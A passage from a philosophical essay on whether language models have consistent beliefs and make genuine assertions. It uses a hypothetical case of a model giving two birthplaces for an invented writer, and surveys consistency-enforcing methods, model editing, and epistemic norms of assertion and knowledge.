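The two cases also differ because a person has to combine two other facts to answer the question about whales' hair consistently, while the model only has to give the same fact in response to a different wording. But researchers could still compare a model's answers with its answers to ambiguous questions, as was done with people. If a model changed its answer about Marsh no more often than its answers to questions with a deliberate shift in meaning, and described the two questions about her as having different meanings, its answers would be weaker evidence of a contradiction.

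### A crowd of speakers

On a rival account, associated with Jacob Andreas and with Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a language model can reproduce many speakers without being any one of them. A model learns from text by many different people, and it can better predict how a document will continue if it detects what kind of person is writing and what that person would believe. It would then answer "Leeds" to a question about Marsh when reproducing one kind of writer and "York" when reproducing another.

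This differs from fragmentation partly in whose beliefs are involved. A fragmented thinker has both pieces of information and uses them for its own purposes, but an actor who plays a biographer from Leeds one night and one from York the next needn't believe what either character says.

The accounts also make different predictions. If the model reproduces speakers, an investigator should be able to change the answer without rewording the question, by changing who seems to be writing, for example by putting the question in a letter from a local historian in Leeds. Claims from the same source should also appear together. If the documents that give Leeds are also wrong about Ben Hale's profession, a prompt that produces the answer Leeds should tend to produce the mistake about Hale too. And a model that writes a debate between two biographers should be able to keep each biographer's claim about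 the city consistent throughout. A table whose rows depend only on the wording of the question predicts none of this. A fragmentationist could add a row for every speaker, but each added row makes the theory easier to fit to any behaviour.

Li and colleagues' experiment counts against a simple version of the speaker view, because writing test sentences in the style of a novel didn't make the model favour the novels' claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also couldn't tell from their model's internal activity which tag had accompanied a claim. If a model doesn't store who made a claim, it can't reliably recall the claim by imitating that speaker. Neither study was designed to test whether models reproduce speakers, though.

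The speaker view also has some difficulty explaining the different answers to the original questions about Marsh. Both users asked an ordinary question in an ordinary conversation, and developers usually train a model to answer such questions as a single assistant. The wording alone would therefore have to suggest a different kind of writer. "Hails from" might do that, since it sounds a little old-fashioned, but the effect would have to be strong enough to change the assistant's answer.

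### A book whose pages disagree

In an interview with MIT Technology Review, reported by The Decoder, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compared a language model to a book that names pizza as the best food on page 5 and pasta on page 17. It would be a mistake to ask which food the book really thinks is best, because a book doesn't think. The comparison drew on Anthropic's finding that Claude uses different mechanisms to recall the colour of a banana and to check it. The Decoder concludes that expecting a model to have the mental coherence of a person might be a category error.

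Lewis's account of fragmentation also applies to the book, because he meant it to cover any body of information, including encyclopedias, data banks and works of fiction. According to the book, pizza is the best food, and according to the book, pasta is the best food, but it does not follow that, according to the book, both are. A model could therefore have a fragmented store of information without having a fragmented mind. The disagreement with Batson's comparison is over whether the model does anything with that information that would justify saying it has beliefs.

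If a model is like a book, it should be able to repeat claims from its training documents but not draw new conclusions from them. Changing what it has stored about Marsh's birthplace should leave every other answer about her unchanged, just as correcting page 5 of a book doesn't change page 17. Showing the model its two answers together shouldn't change either of them, since opening a book at both pages doesn't alter the text. People often do revise an answer when they see that it contradicts another.

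Models that solve problems using a planted claim seem to do more than a book can, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. Slocum and colleagues used so many documents that some may have spelled out consequences that the model later repeated. Sutradhar and Roger supplied their new claims in the prompt, so the models didn't have to retrieve the claims from their weights.

The question about the river could avoid both problems if no training document mentioned Marsh and either river together. To name the Ouse after "hails from" and the Aire after "born", a model would have to retrieve a different city each time and combine it with stored information about that city. If it did this consistently for many invented people, the comparison with a book would no longer fit. If it named the Aire both times, or named a river at random, it might do little more with its claims about her than repeat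 them.

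## Can the model be brought to a single answer?

When a model gives two different cities for Ada Marsh, its users can try to get a single answer by showing it both answers, running a program that searches its answers for a consistent set, or retraining it to give the same city for every wording of the question. Any of these methods can result in the wrong city.

### Showing the model its own answers

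Suppose a model says a woman was born in Leeds, and the user replies, "Are you sure? I think she was born in York." If the model then says York, it may have weighed the two claims and chosen the better one. But a model that gives way to any objection would also say York, and if it had answered York first, it would have switched to Leeds when the user suggested Leeds.

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard for this behaviour. Some models abandon their answers more readily than others, but on average a model should not do so more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. One Llama model in Pal and colleagues' study fails this standard because it abandoned answers more readily when it was more confident in them. But a model can meet the standard without resolving any conflict. For example, a model that is 95% sure of Leeds under one wording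 and 95% sure of York under another can meet it by defending Leeds in one conversation and York in the next.

A better test would show the model both answers, with no user who prefers either, and reverse their order in half the trials. A model that has resolved the conflict should choose the same city each time, however the investigator words the final question. The investigator could also replace one answer with Hull, which the model has never given. If the model often chooses Hull, it is following the prompt.

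Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, did something similar with yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. Before each new question, they put three of the model's earlier answers in the prompt. For example, the model had answered that swallows have gills, but it answered that they don't when the prompt began with its earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

The researchers measured consistency with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The model's answers obeyed 72.5% of the rules that applied to them. This rose to 81.0% when the prompt contained the earlier answers most likely to clash with the new one, but was almost unchanged, at 72.3%, when it contained random earlier answers about the same animal or plant. Including earlier answers could also cause new errors. When the prompt included the model's mistaken answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model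 no longer answered correctly that a poodle is a dog.

### Searching for a consistent set

BeliefBank also includes a program called a constraint solver, which changes the recorded answers without consulting the model again. It looks for the set of answers with the lowest cost:

cost = (confidence of each answer it changes) + (weight of each rule it leaves broken)

Suppose a model answers yes to "Ada Marsh was born in Leeds" with a confidence of 0.9 and yes to "Ada Marsh was born in York" with 0.8. If a strict rule allows only one birthplace, the solver drops York, because the penalty for that is 0.8 and the penalty for dropping Leeds is 0.9. Now add the answer that York registered her birth, with a confidence of 0.6, and a rule with a weight of 0.5 that people are born where their births are registered. The penalty for dropping York rises to 1.3, because that also breaks the new rule, so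 the solver drops Leeds instead. The outcome depends on which related questions someone asks, and a mistaken answer about the register would count as much as a correct one.

These are the results after the last batch of questions. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of true sentences the model accepts with the share of accepted sentences that are true.

| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
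|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random earlier answers in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The solver improved accuracy as well as consistency, but some of the gain came from information in the rules that the researchers supplied. The original model answered yes far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. The false ones included "A poodle is a bathroom." Many of the 2,612 rules stated that nothing belongs to two particular categories at once, so the solver could remove a lot of false answers. The solver also introduced errors. For example, the model had correctly rejected the claim that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice.

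*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that needs no ready-made rules. When asked whether giraffes or spiders give live birth, the model in the paper labelled both answers true, with higher confidence for spiders. REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would support each answer, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". It then prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether the answer follows from them. It repeats this process for the supporting statements and adds the negation of each statement. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question, and a solver finds the way to remove its contradictions that has the lowest total penalty.

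On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose to about 96%, from between 85.7% and 88.2%. Accuracy barely changed (−0.2 to +1.0 percentage points). The two systems used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that consistency alone does little for accuracy when the same model produces both the rules and the mistakes. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the model's correct answer that deltas don't always provide fresh water.

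Neither system changes the model's weights, so anyone who asks the model the two questions about Marsh without the solver can still get both Leeds and York as answers.

### Many authors in one model

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson suggest that some contradictions arise when a model combines the views of many authors, and that the model can remove them by its own reasoning. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), they propose that training amounts to a separate vote on each sentence. Suppose three biographers write about Ada Marsh:

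| | She was born at Mill House | Mill House was in York | She was born in York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biographer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second biographer | Yes | No | No |
| Third biographer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second biographer thinks Mill House was in Leeds, and the third thinks Marsh was born in a Leeds hospital. Each biographer is consistent, but a majority thinks she was born in Mill House, a majority thinks Mill House was in York, and a majority thinks she was not born in York. This kind of contradiction between majority views is called a discursive dilemma.

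A dilemma of this kind needs at least three linked sentences. "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in York" can't both have majority support, because no consistent author accepts both. Betz and Richardson's account therefore doesn't explain why the city in a model's answer changes with the wording, but it could explain why the model's answers about the house and the city are inconsistent.

They define the vote ratio for a sentence *s* among *n* authors as

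VR(*s*) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if author *i* asserts the sentence, 0 if the author denies it, and 0.5 otherwise. The ratios for the three sentences about Marsh are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. As credences, these numbers are perfectly coherent. Someone who decided to trust one of the three biographers, chosen at random, should have exactly those credences. The contradiction appears only when we count every sentence above one half as something the model believes.

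Betz and Richardson's test is also stricter than the rules of probability. If three statements can't all be true, their probabilities can add up to as much as 2, but the test requires the two lowest to add up to no more than 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 would therefore fail the test, although a rational person could have those credences.

To test whether a model's probabilities follow such a vote, the researchers created 120 artificial societies of 5 to 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height, and wrote texts about the ranking in a simple artificial language. The researchers trained a new model on each society's texts. When more than two thirds of the authors could express a view on a sentence, the model's probability was usually close to the vote ratio. Some models failed the test on as many as one in five sets of three sentences.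 The models' failure rates correlated at 0.54 with those of the votes.

The remedy draws on reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method in which people adjust their beliefs until they fit together. The model starts with sentences to which it assigns a high probability, writes texts that draw conclusions from them, and trains on those texts. Sometimes it writes a conclusion to which it had assigned a low probability, and training on the conclusion raises that probability. In one group of societies, 600 rounds reduced violations from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, report that a similar procedure also makes models' credences more coherent.

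A model that accepted the majority view about Marsh could infer from the first two sentences that she was born in York, or just as well infer from the last two that she wasn't born at Mill House. Either inference removes the contradiction, but if the second biographer is right, either leaves the model with a false belief. The 2022 experiments couldn't show whether models tend toward true or false beliefs, because the artificial societies had no true ranking. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that reflective equilibrium improves accuracy in large language models. That seems more likely for facts with many connections to other facts than for an obscure person's birthplace.

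### Training for agreement

Developers can also train a model on reworded questions. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions that a Llama model had answered reliably in some wordings but not others. Choi then fine-tuned three small models on examples that instructed them to restate each question, write a paraphrase, and check that the same option was still correct. Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, had asked for paraphrases only in the prompt.

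He measured how much accuracy on a question varied across three wordings, using the standard deviation, and converted the average into a score:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

The table converts his scores back into percentage points, so a lower spread means more consistent performance.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
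| Llama-3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six comparisons. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Only the fine-tuned models received a prompt that asked for a paraphrase, so the prompt may account for part of the difference. A model that gave Leeds as Marsh's birthplace under all three wordings would have a spread of zero, the best possible result, even if she was born in York.

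Yu and colleagues used a measure that a model can't satisfy by being wrong every time. They had trained their paraphrase writer with a reward that was zero if a paraphrase changed the question's meaning, and higher if it differed from other paraphrases and caused a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the resulting paraphrases and tested it with up to eight new wordings of each question:

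| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Correct under every wording | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Correct under at least one wording | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

The pattern was the same when other models wrote the test paraphrases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more reliable on questions it could already answer. But the last row fell on both tests, so the model also now always got some questions wrong that it had sometimes answered correctly before.

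A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two answers for each of 100 people's birthplaces, one of them correct, and gives one answer under 60% of wordings and the other under 40%. Suppose also that the more frequent answer is correct for 70 people. Average accuracy is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%. If training makes the model always give the more frequent answer, average accuracy rises to 70%, and the number of people whose birthplace it gets right under every wording rises from 0 to 70. But the number it gets right under at least one wording falls from 100 to 70. For the other 30 people, who might include Ada Marsh, the model now gives the false answer under every wording.

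### Editing a single fact

If a developer knows that Marsh was born in York, they can try to edit that fact alone. Researchers test such edits with RippleEdits, a set of questions that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. *PropMEND* (2025) explains that some of these questions ask about the edited fact in different words or about facts that follow from it, while others check that unrelated facts have stayed the same. For Marsh, suitable questions might use her pen name, ask which river runs through her native city, or, if she is Ben Hale's sister, ask where his sister was born.

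*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 separate edits with each of three methods. Edits made with MEMIT carried over to other names for the subject only 13% of the time, so changing a fact about "Ada Marsh" could leave the old answer in place under her pen name. That would give the model a conflict it may not have had before. The other two methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored 100% on this test, but all three scored only 19% to 26% on facts that followed logically from the edit. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models do better on such facts.

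The self-training experiments suggest one reason why editing a fact in a model can fail to change the beliefs that follow from it. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of Betz and Richardson's work, reports that a new belief spread rationally through their models' other beliefs only when the models trained on texts they had written themselves. An edit that changes one fact doesn't include this training.

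It is also hard to say what a perfect edit would change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems, including some about how to define the task and whether language models have beliefs to edit at all. They judge edits against an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises all its degrees of belief by the rules of probability.

Suppose such an agent has a credence of 0.6 that Marsh was born in Leeds and 0.4 that she was born in York. It thinks there is a 90% chance that she went to school in Leeds if she was born there, and a 20% chance if she was born in York. Its credence that she went to school in Leeds is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If it becomes certain that she was born in York, that credence should fall to 0.2. No rule of logic connects her birthplace with her school, so a test that treats them as unrelated would count this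 change as damage. A developer would also have to decide how certain the edited model should be. If the developer chooses a credence of 0.9 in York, the model's credence in a Leeds school should be 0.27.

### A belief or a uniform response?

Suppose one of these methods makes the model answer York under every wording. The two papers by Kassner and colleagues imply different standards for calling this a belief. The REFLEX paper counts a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, and a model that always answers York would pass that test. The BeliefBank paper also expects consistent answers to paraphrases and correct answers about what follows from the statement. By that standard, a model that always answers York but names the Aire as the river in Marsh's native city has learned a response but does not hold the belief.

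Probe results from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model trained to assert a claim may still represent a rival claim as more true. Repeatedly training a model to say York might likewise change its answers without changing which city it represents as her birthplace.

An investigator could train the model on 50 wordings of the question and test it on 50 others, along with tasks that never ask for her birthplace, such as ordering her birth certificate or deciding whether she can enter the prize for natives of Leeds. If the model relied on York in all of these, it would meet most of the conditions for belief discussed earlier. The investigator could also remove the attention heads that support York and see whether the model went back to answering Leeds. If it did, the old claim would still be in the network, but the model might still believe York, just as a biographer who has settled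 on York may still remember the record that says Leeds. The evidence against a belief in York would be stronger if the model still relied on Leeds for some decisions with no heads removed.

The investigator should also train a second copy of the model in the same way to answer that Marsh was born in Leeds. If Marsh was born in York and both copies passed every test equally well, the training would have created a belief in each copy, and the second copy's belief would be false.

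## What is an assertion by such a model worth?

Most people who want to know where Ada Marsh was born will ask a model once, in whatever words come to mind, and read one answer. Suppose the model correctly replies "Ada Marsh was born in Leeds", but would have replied "York" if the user had asked which city she hails from. If a person had given this answer, we could ask whether they were entitled to say it and whether we could learn her birthplace from them, but with a model we first have to ask whether it has asserted anything.

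### Does the model assert anything?

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, they must serve to inform people about the world), and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction either model.

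Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people have pressed a button to report wrong readings. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm, so pressing the button doesn't punish it. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots, because having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

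Williams and Bayne think assertion can come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has some, but perhaps not all, of the abilities that assertion requires. They call her a proto-asserter and apply the same term to chatbots. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can switch between stating, asking and pretending. It can also usually defend a claim, explain its reasons, avoid contradicting the claim in the next sentence, and retract the claim when someone shows that it is unsupported.

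Conflicting answers cast doubt on only some of these conditions. The model's outputs can still have a descriptive function, just as a faulty thermometer's function is still to show the temperature. A model also doesn't gain or lose interests by contradicting itself. But its credibility is harder to track, because a user who has only seen the answer "Leeds" can't tell that someone else got "York".

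The greater threat is to commitment and retraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, someone who asserts a claim shouldn't later blatantly contradict it. The model might keep to Leeds throughout one conversation and then answer York in the next. Its retractions are also limited to a single conversation. If a user shows it Marsh's birth certificate, it may withdraw the answer York, but its weights stay the same, so it can give York again to the next person who asks in the same words. We wouldn't say that a biographer had retracted a claim if she took it back on Monday and repeated it to someone else on Tuesday.

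A defender of the model could treat each conversation as a separate speaker, so that no speaker asserts both cities. But then the model's correct answers in other conversations would give a user no reason to trust its current answer, since they would have come from other speakers.

A person or company may also make the assertion through the model. Philip Nickel compares a machine that speaks to a young girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. On this view, if a museum endorses everything its chatbot tells visitors about local writers, the museum may have asserted both that Marsh was born in Leeds and that she was born in York. Williams and Bayne object that someone using a general-purpose chatbot usually can't identify anyone who is responsible for its answers as the father is for the girl's words. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act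 Responsibility Gaps*, finds that the chatbot itself is the best candidate for responsibility, which leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening what we mean by responsibility.

Marsili takes the pluralist position that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That seems right for the answer about Marsh, which serves to inform the user but carries very little lasting commitment. Even if it isn't a full assertion, we can compare it with the standards philosophers apply to human speakers.

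### Three standards for one true answer

Timothy Williamson argues that you must assert something only if you know it, partly by considering lotteries. If someone has bought one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result, it seems wrong to tell them flatly that their ticket didn't win. You don't know that it lost, even though it almost certainly did.

A model with no settled belief about Marsh's birthplace breaks this rule if it names one, because on the usual view knowledge requires belief. If the model does believe Leeds, but only because Leeds is the more probable of two answers, its position is like yours in the lottery, except that it is much less likely to be right. Whether it could know her birthplace in some other way depends partly on how easily it could have been wrong.

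Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects Williamson's rule and proposes that one should assert only what it is reasonable for one to believe. The speaker doesn't have to believe it, so a model without beliefs doesn't automatically break this rule. Whether its answer follows the rule depends largely on the documents. If 60 documents give Leeds and 40 equally good ones give York, the evidence supports a slight preference for Leeds, not a flat statement. If the Leeds documents quote the birth register and the York documents all copy one newspaper's mistake, it is reasonable to believe Leeds.

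However, the rule also requires the speaker to make the statement at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. Our model has the same evidence when it answers York, so the strength of that evidence doesn't explain why it answered Leeds this time. The register may be part of the explanation, since the model might never have learned the Leeds claim without it, but the newspaper's mistake explains the answer York in the same way. The model therefore seems to break the second part of the rule even when it satisfies the first.

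*Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) explains that, on Robert Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to respond to appropriate challenges by justifying the claim, showing that the challenger has no right to the objection, or withdrawing the claim. The assertion also allows listeners to repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. Brandom doesn't add a rule about what one may assert in the first place, so the model can answer "Leeds" without breaking a rule, but it violates its duty to respond if it can't meet a challenge and won't withdraw the answer.

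For Brandom, an appropriate challenge to an assertion is an incompatible assertion that seems to have an equal claim to be right. A user could therefore challenge the answer "Leeds" by quoting the model's answer "York" from another conversation. Shapiro adds that a speaker committed to one claim isn't entitled to assert an incompatible one. If the model counts as a single speaker and has withdrawn neither answer, it isn't entitled to assert either, including the correct one.

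The model didn't observe Marsh's birth, so it can justify its answer only by arguing from other claims or citing someone else. It can meet the challenge if it has a search tool and finds the register, but not by repeating that she was born in Leeds or citing an invented biography. Without adequate support, its authority is of little use to listeners either. If two users disagree about Marsh and each says "the model told me", neither gains an advantage, because they are relying on the same source for opposite claims.

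Researchers have also asked ordinary people when it is acceptable to say something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in early experiments by John Turri, most participants said that a woman should not tell a guest she owned a 1990 Rolex when her inventory listed one by mistake. This result favoured a rule that assertions must be true or known. When later experiments asked whether such statements were permissible, instead of whether the speaker should make them, most participants accepted false statements that had good support. Reuter and Brössel also tested true statements without good support, and found that justification predicted people's judgments better than truth or knowledge. On this evidence, people would probably criticise the model's answer about Marsh if it had no good grounds, even though it was true.

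### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

You walk into a café, look at the clock and conclude that it is 4.35. You are right, but only by coincidence, because the clock stopped several days ago. Most philosophers would say that you don't know the time. One popular explanation is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If you had looked five minutes later, you would have been wrong.

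This definition needs some care in Marsh's case. She was born long before anyone asked the model about her, so the claim that she was born in Leeds couldn't easily have been false. The same problem arises in mathematics. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 97 is a prime number, and the coin lands on the side for "prime". That belief could not have been false, because 97 is prime, but the coin could easily have led to the belief that it isn't. A better definition therefore looks at the method:

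*A belief is safe if, in every situation close to the actual one, the same method of answering the same question would have led to a true belief.*

If we treat the model's answer as a belief for the sake of argument, it seems to fail this condition:

1. If the user had asked which city Marsh hails from, the model would have answered York, which is false.
2. The user could easily have asked in those words, and would have been asking the same question.
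3. The model would have used the same method, which is to answer from its weights.
4. So the answer Leeds is not safe.

One reply is that only the wording actually used matters. On this view, the model's method is answering the exact question "Where was Ada Marsh born?", rather than answering from its weights in general. With greedy decoding, the model always answers that question with "Leeds". Similarly, a birdwatcher who can recognise a kestrel in daylight still knows one when she sees it at noon, even if she confuses kestrels with other birds at dusk.

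If we always described methods this narrowly, we would count far too many lucky answers as safe. A clock stopped at 4.35 is right every time someone looks at it at 4.35, so that reading would be safe. A model that guesses Marsh's birthplace under greedy decoding makes the same guess whenever someone repeats the question, so every correct guess would be safe too. Still, the reply is hard to dismiss outright, because philosophers have no agreed rule for how narrowly to describe a method.

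Daylight also helps the birdwatcher because it shows her the features that distinguish kestrels from other birds. The word "born" may have no such connection with the right city, but it could. For example, if documents based on birth registers tend to use "born in" while gossip columns prefer "hails from", the word "born" would lead the model towards better information.

An investigator could check this with other people whose documents disagree but whose birthplaces are certain. If the model gave the right birthplace 95% of the time when asked with "born" and 40% of the time when asked with "hails from", it would be reasonable to treat the two wordings as different methods, and Leeds might be a safe answer after all. If it was right about half the time with each wording, asking with "born" would be no better than picking one of the two cities at random.

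The argument also depends on how easily the user could have chosen the other wording. If only one contrived question in a thousand got the answer York, the answer Leeds could still be safe. A model that relied on Leeds in every other task might even have a safe belief and merely misreport it under that wording. The argument is much stronger against a model that answers York to half of all ordinary wordings. If the model samples its answers, so that the same question has a 40% chance of getting York, describing the method more narrowly doesn't make the answer Leeds safe.

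### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

A source can be useful without believing what it reports. Lackey's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a teacher called Stella. She is a firm creationist, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution, and she tells her students that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She seems right to tell them this although she doesn't believe it, and they seem to learn something from her that she doesn't know herself.

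Not everyone accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, Elizabeth Fricker holds that a speaker can tell people something, in the sense of letting them know what the speaker already knows, only if the speaker knows it. On her view, Stella doesn't properly tell her students about human evolution, and a model without beliefs couldn't properly tell a user about Marsh. The students might still gain knowledge from Stella in another way, as they could from a book.

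If Stella's students can learn from her, a model's lack of belief isn't enough to make its answers worthless. Suppose the model's answer, "Leeds", comes from an accurate biography in its training documents. A user might then seem to be in the same position as one of Stella's students, with the biography in place of the scientific evidence.

But Stella chooses what to teach because of the evidence, and would give the same answer if a student worded the question differently. Our model is more like a teacher who has two textbooks, only one accurate, and reads from whichever one the student's wording brings to mind. When she reads from the accurate book, her answer comes from a reliable source, but her students are still lucky, because she could just as easily have opened the other one. A user who learns from the model that Marsh was born in Leeds is lucky in the same way.

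The user needs a reliable connection between the good document and the answer. A model that answered Leeds under every ordinary wording, because its training had given more weight to accurate biographies, could provide that connection even if it believed nothing. The user could instead ask the model to find the biography and then read it themselves. Their knowledge would then rest on the biography, and the model would have served as a search tool.

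This doesn't depend on treating the model as a speaker. Magnus (2025) distinguishes viewing chatbots as agents that make assertions from viewing them as technologies for transmitting information. Mallory (2023) regards conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, but argues that people can gain knowledge from it much as they do from measuring devices. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer without thinking that it believes anything, but not if it shows 18 degrees in the left hand and 25 in the right, even if one of the readings is correct.

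### One hundred questions

A simple example shows how much of a model's accuracy can depend on wording. Take 100 factual questions. The model answers 50 correctly under every wording, 20 correctly under half of the wordings, and 30 correctly under none. If a user asks each question once, in a wording chosen at random, the average number of correct answers is

50 + (20 × ½) = 60

Ten of those 60 answers would have been wrong under other wordings. These ten are the most likely to fail the safety condition, and nothing in the answers distinguishes them from the other 50. A second model that answered 60 questions correctly under every wording and 40 under none would have the same average score, but its correct answers wouldn't depend on the wording.

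Asking the first model again in different words is more useful than repeating the same wording, which reveals nothing under greedy decoding. Suppose the user asks each question twice, choosing both wordings at random, and each of the 20 unstable questions has only one wrong answer that competes with the right one. Both answers will be correct for the 50 stable questions and, on average, for 5 of the unstable ones, for a total of 55 matching, correct pairs.

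How much the user can conclude from a matching pair depends on what the model does with the 30 questions it always gets wrong:

| On the 30 questions it always gets wrong, the model | Matching pairs | Matching pairs that are correct | Share of matching pairs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives the same wrong answer twice | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| Repeats its wrong answer on 20 and varies it on 10 | 80 | 55 | 69% |
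| Always repeats the same wrong answer | 90 | 55 | 61% |

Agreement between two answers is strong evidence that they are right in the first case, but in the last it is hardly better than a single answer, which is correct 60% of the time. Even if ten different wordings all get the same answer there, the chance that it is correct is only about 62.5%. This is because nearly all the questions that pass this test are among the 80 on which the model never changes its answer, and it is consistently wrong on 30 of those. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes give stable but wrong answers, so this is a real possibility.

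Asking again in different wordings is much better at exposing the unstable questions. With five wordings chosen at random, about 19 of the 20 would, on average, produce both answers at least once. But the user still wouldn't know which answer was right. A majority vote over any odd number of wordings would leave the average score at 60, because the correct answer to each unstable question would win only half the time.

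Real users may also detect fewer of the unstable questions than this calculation suggests, because they don't choose wordings at random. Someone who follows "Where was Ada Marsh born?" with "In which city was Ada Marsh born?" has kept the word that makes the model answer Leeds. The answers match because both questions contain "born", so the second answer doesn't confirm the first.

### Three ways to report a disagreement

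A model that has learned both claims about Marsh could give a flat answer, a hedged answer, or a statement about its sources. If we treat each as a report of what is in the documents, the user learns more from some than from others.

"Ada Marsh was born in Leeds" leaves out the disagreement. Lackey's second rule, as McGlynn (2008) describes it, is that speakers shouldn't make a statement if it is reasonable for them to believe it will be misleading. A biographer who had found both cities in the records would usually break this rule by naming only Leeds, even if she was right, because readers would think the matter was settled. It is harder to say that a model breaks the rule if its information about York has no effect when the question contains "born", but the user could still be misled in the same way.

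"She was probably born in Leeds" is a weaker claim than "She was born in Leeds", and it suits a case where 60 documents give Leeds and 40 give York. But the answers still conflict if one user is told "probably Leeds" and another "probably York", since the two cities can't both be more likely than not. "She may have been born in Leeds" is compatible with "She may have been born in York", but it tells the user very little. Neither hedge shows whether the sources conflict or contain hardly any information.

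"Some sources give Leeds and others give York" is a claim about the documents. It is true whichever city she was born in, and the model can give it in reply to both wordings without contradicting itself. It could even satisfy Williamson's rule, since one can know that sources disagree without knowing which is right. The user also learns which two claims to check.

A statement that sources disagree needs support like any other. If a user asks which sources disagree, the model should be able to cite at least one for each city, and it may not be able to do this reliably from its weights alone. The statement can also mislead if 99 documents quote the birth register and one has a misprint, because it makes the two claims sound equally well supported. It would be better for the model to say "The birth register gives Leeds, but one newspaper gives York", which would also answer the question.

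How much detail a user needs depends on what they will do with the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a host who is fairly sure, but not certain, that a defrosted curry contains no cheese. Saying without qualification that it contains none may be acceptable if the guest mildly dislikes cheese, but not if the guest has a deadly dairy allergy. Someone who wants Marsh's birthplace for a pub quiz may be satisfied with "probably Leeds", but someone about to put up a plaque needs to hear about York too, and should check the register before ordering it.
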